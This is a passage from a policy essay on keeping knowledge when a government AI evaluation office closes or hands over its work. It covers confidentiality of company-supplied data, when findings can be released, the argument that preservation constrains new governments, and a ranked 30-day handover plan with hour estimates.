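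Under the House bill, information that companies give the institute would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the institute could not publish it without the company's consent. Developers might share more on those terms. But if the institute later lost its copy, the only other one might belong to the company it was checking. The clause doesn't appear to forbid keeping a sealed copy at another cleared agency, which would solve most of the problem.

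Some secrets can be released sooner than others. Findings about one model's hacking ability become less sensitive once the developer has fixed the flaws or newer models have overtaken it, so an office could review them for release after two years. Methods may need to stay secret longer. In the meantime, the office could publish an index with the title, date and subject of each report, so that future officials and members of Congress would know what to ask for. It could leave out any entry that would itself reveal too much.

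### Does preserving knowledge limit elected governments?

Some people object that measures like these let one government constrain the next. A new president who thinks the institute is testing the wrong things should be able to change its work, but experienced officials can make that difficult. The official who complained to Allott about promotion also said that ministers dislike people who have "seen it all before" because they can become "'no' people", and the ministers are sometimes right.

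The objection applies most strongly to statutes and protected posts. AI changes every few months, so a long list of legal duties, like the one in the Great American AI Act draft, could keep staff working on subjects that no longer matter. The five-year limit in the AI Security and Innovation Act partly addresses this, since Congress would have to decide again whether it wanted the institute. But the limit might also lead good testers to start leaving in the fourth year.

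Decision logs, handovers and archives don't stop a new government from doing anything. A minister who knows why the last government chose a threshold can abolish it more confidently than one who has to guess, and can explain that decision to Parliament. A government might still prefer that nobody could look up what its predecessor found, but voters seem to have little reason to support that.

### A handover plan for 30 days' notice

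Suppose a government tells a 40-person evaluation office that it will close in 30 days and that another agency will take over its work. That leaves about 21 working days, or 6,720 hours of staff time. People will also be applying for jobs and finishing tests, so suppose they can spare 30% of that time, or about 2,000 hours, for preserving knowledge. The table ranks the tasks by how much useful knowledge each hour is likely to preserve. Both the ranking and the hours are estimates.

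| Rank | Task | Hours | Why it ranks there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop automatic deletion and name someone at the new agency to look after the files | 8 | Deletion is the one loss nobody can reverse |
| 2 | List each person's private contact details, the subjects they will answer questions on, and any conflicts of interest | 10 | It takes 15 minutes each, and Melling's email shows how much it can save |
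| 3 | List the skills that only one or two people have | 22 | It shows where to spend the remaining time |
| 4 | Write an index of the main files, with every name the office has used | 30 | Successors cannot use an archive they cannot search |
| 5 | Write down the reasons for the ten most important rules and thresholds | 40 | These last for years and are very hard to reconstruct |
| 6 | Introduce the successors to the right people at five AI companies | 30 | A joint call passes on some trust as well as a phone number |
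| 7 | Record eight senior testers talking through puzzling transcripts | 48 | It captures some of their judgement |
| 8 | Log failed approaches, with dates and model names | 50 | It saves successors from repeating expensive mistakes |
| 9 | Have a newcomer repeat three important tests using only the files | 240 | It reveals missing steps while the original testers can still supply them |
| 10 | Tidy the test code and release whatever is safe | 300 | It creates outside copies, but the work is slow |
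| 11 | Finish reports on incomplete tests | About 1,200 | The findings will date quickly, and raw results with a short note may be enough |

The tasks need not start in order of rank. The repeated tests should begin in the first week, because they take longest to reveal a problem and the tester who can fix it may leave early. If the new agency has not chosen its staff, a colleague from another team can play the newcomer. For classified work, everyone involved needs the right clearance. The successors should apply for theirs on the first day, since approval could easily take longer than the 30 days.

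The office should not write a long general report on lessons learned. Writing it would take time from the most experienced people, and NASA's experience suggests that few successors would read it.

The first eight tasks take 238 hours, or about six hours per person. An office could do them once a year, except for the calls to companies, which need a successor. The staff of 18F got no formal notice, so they had no time to do any of these tasks.
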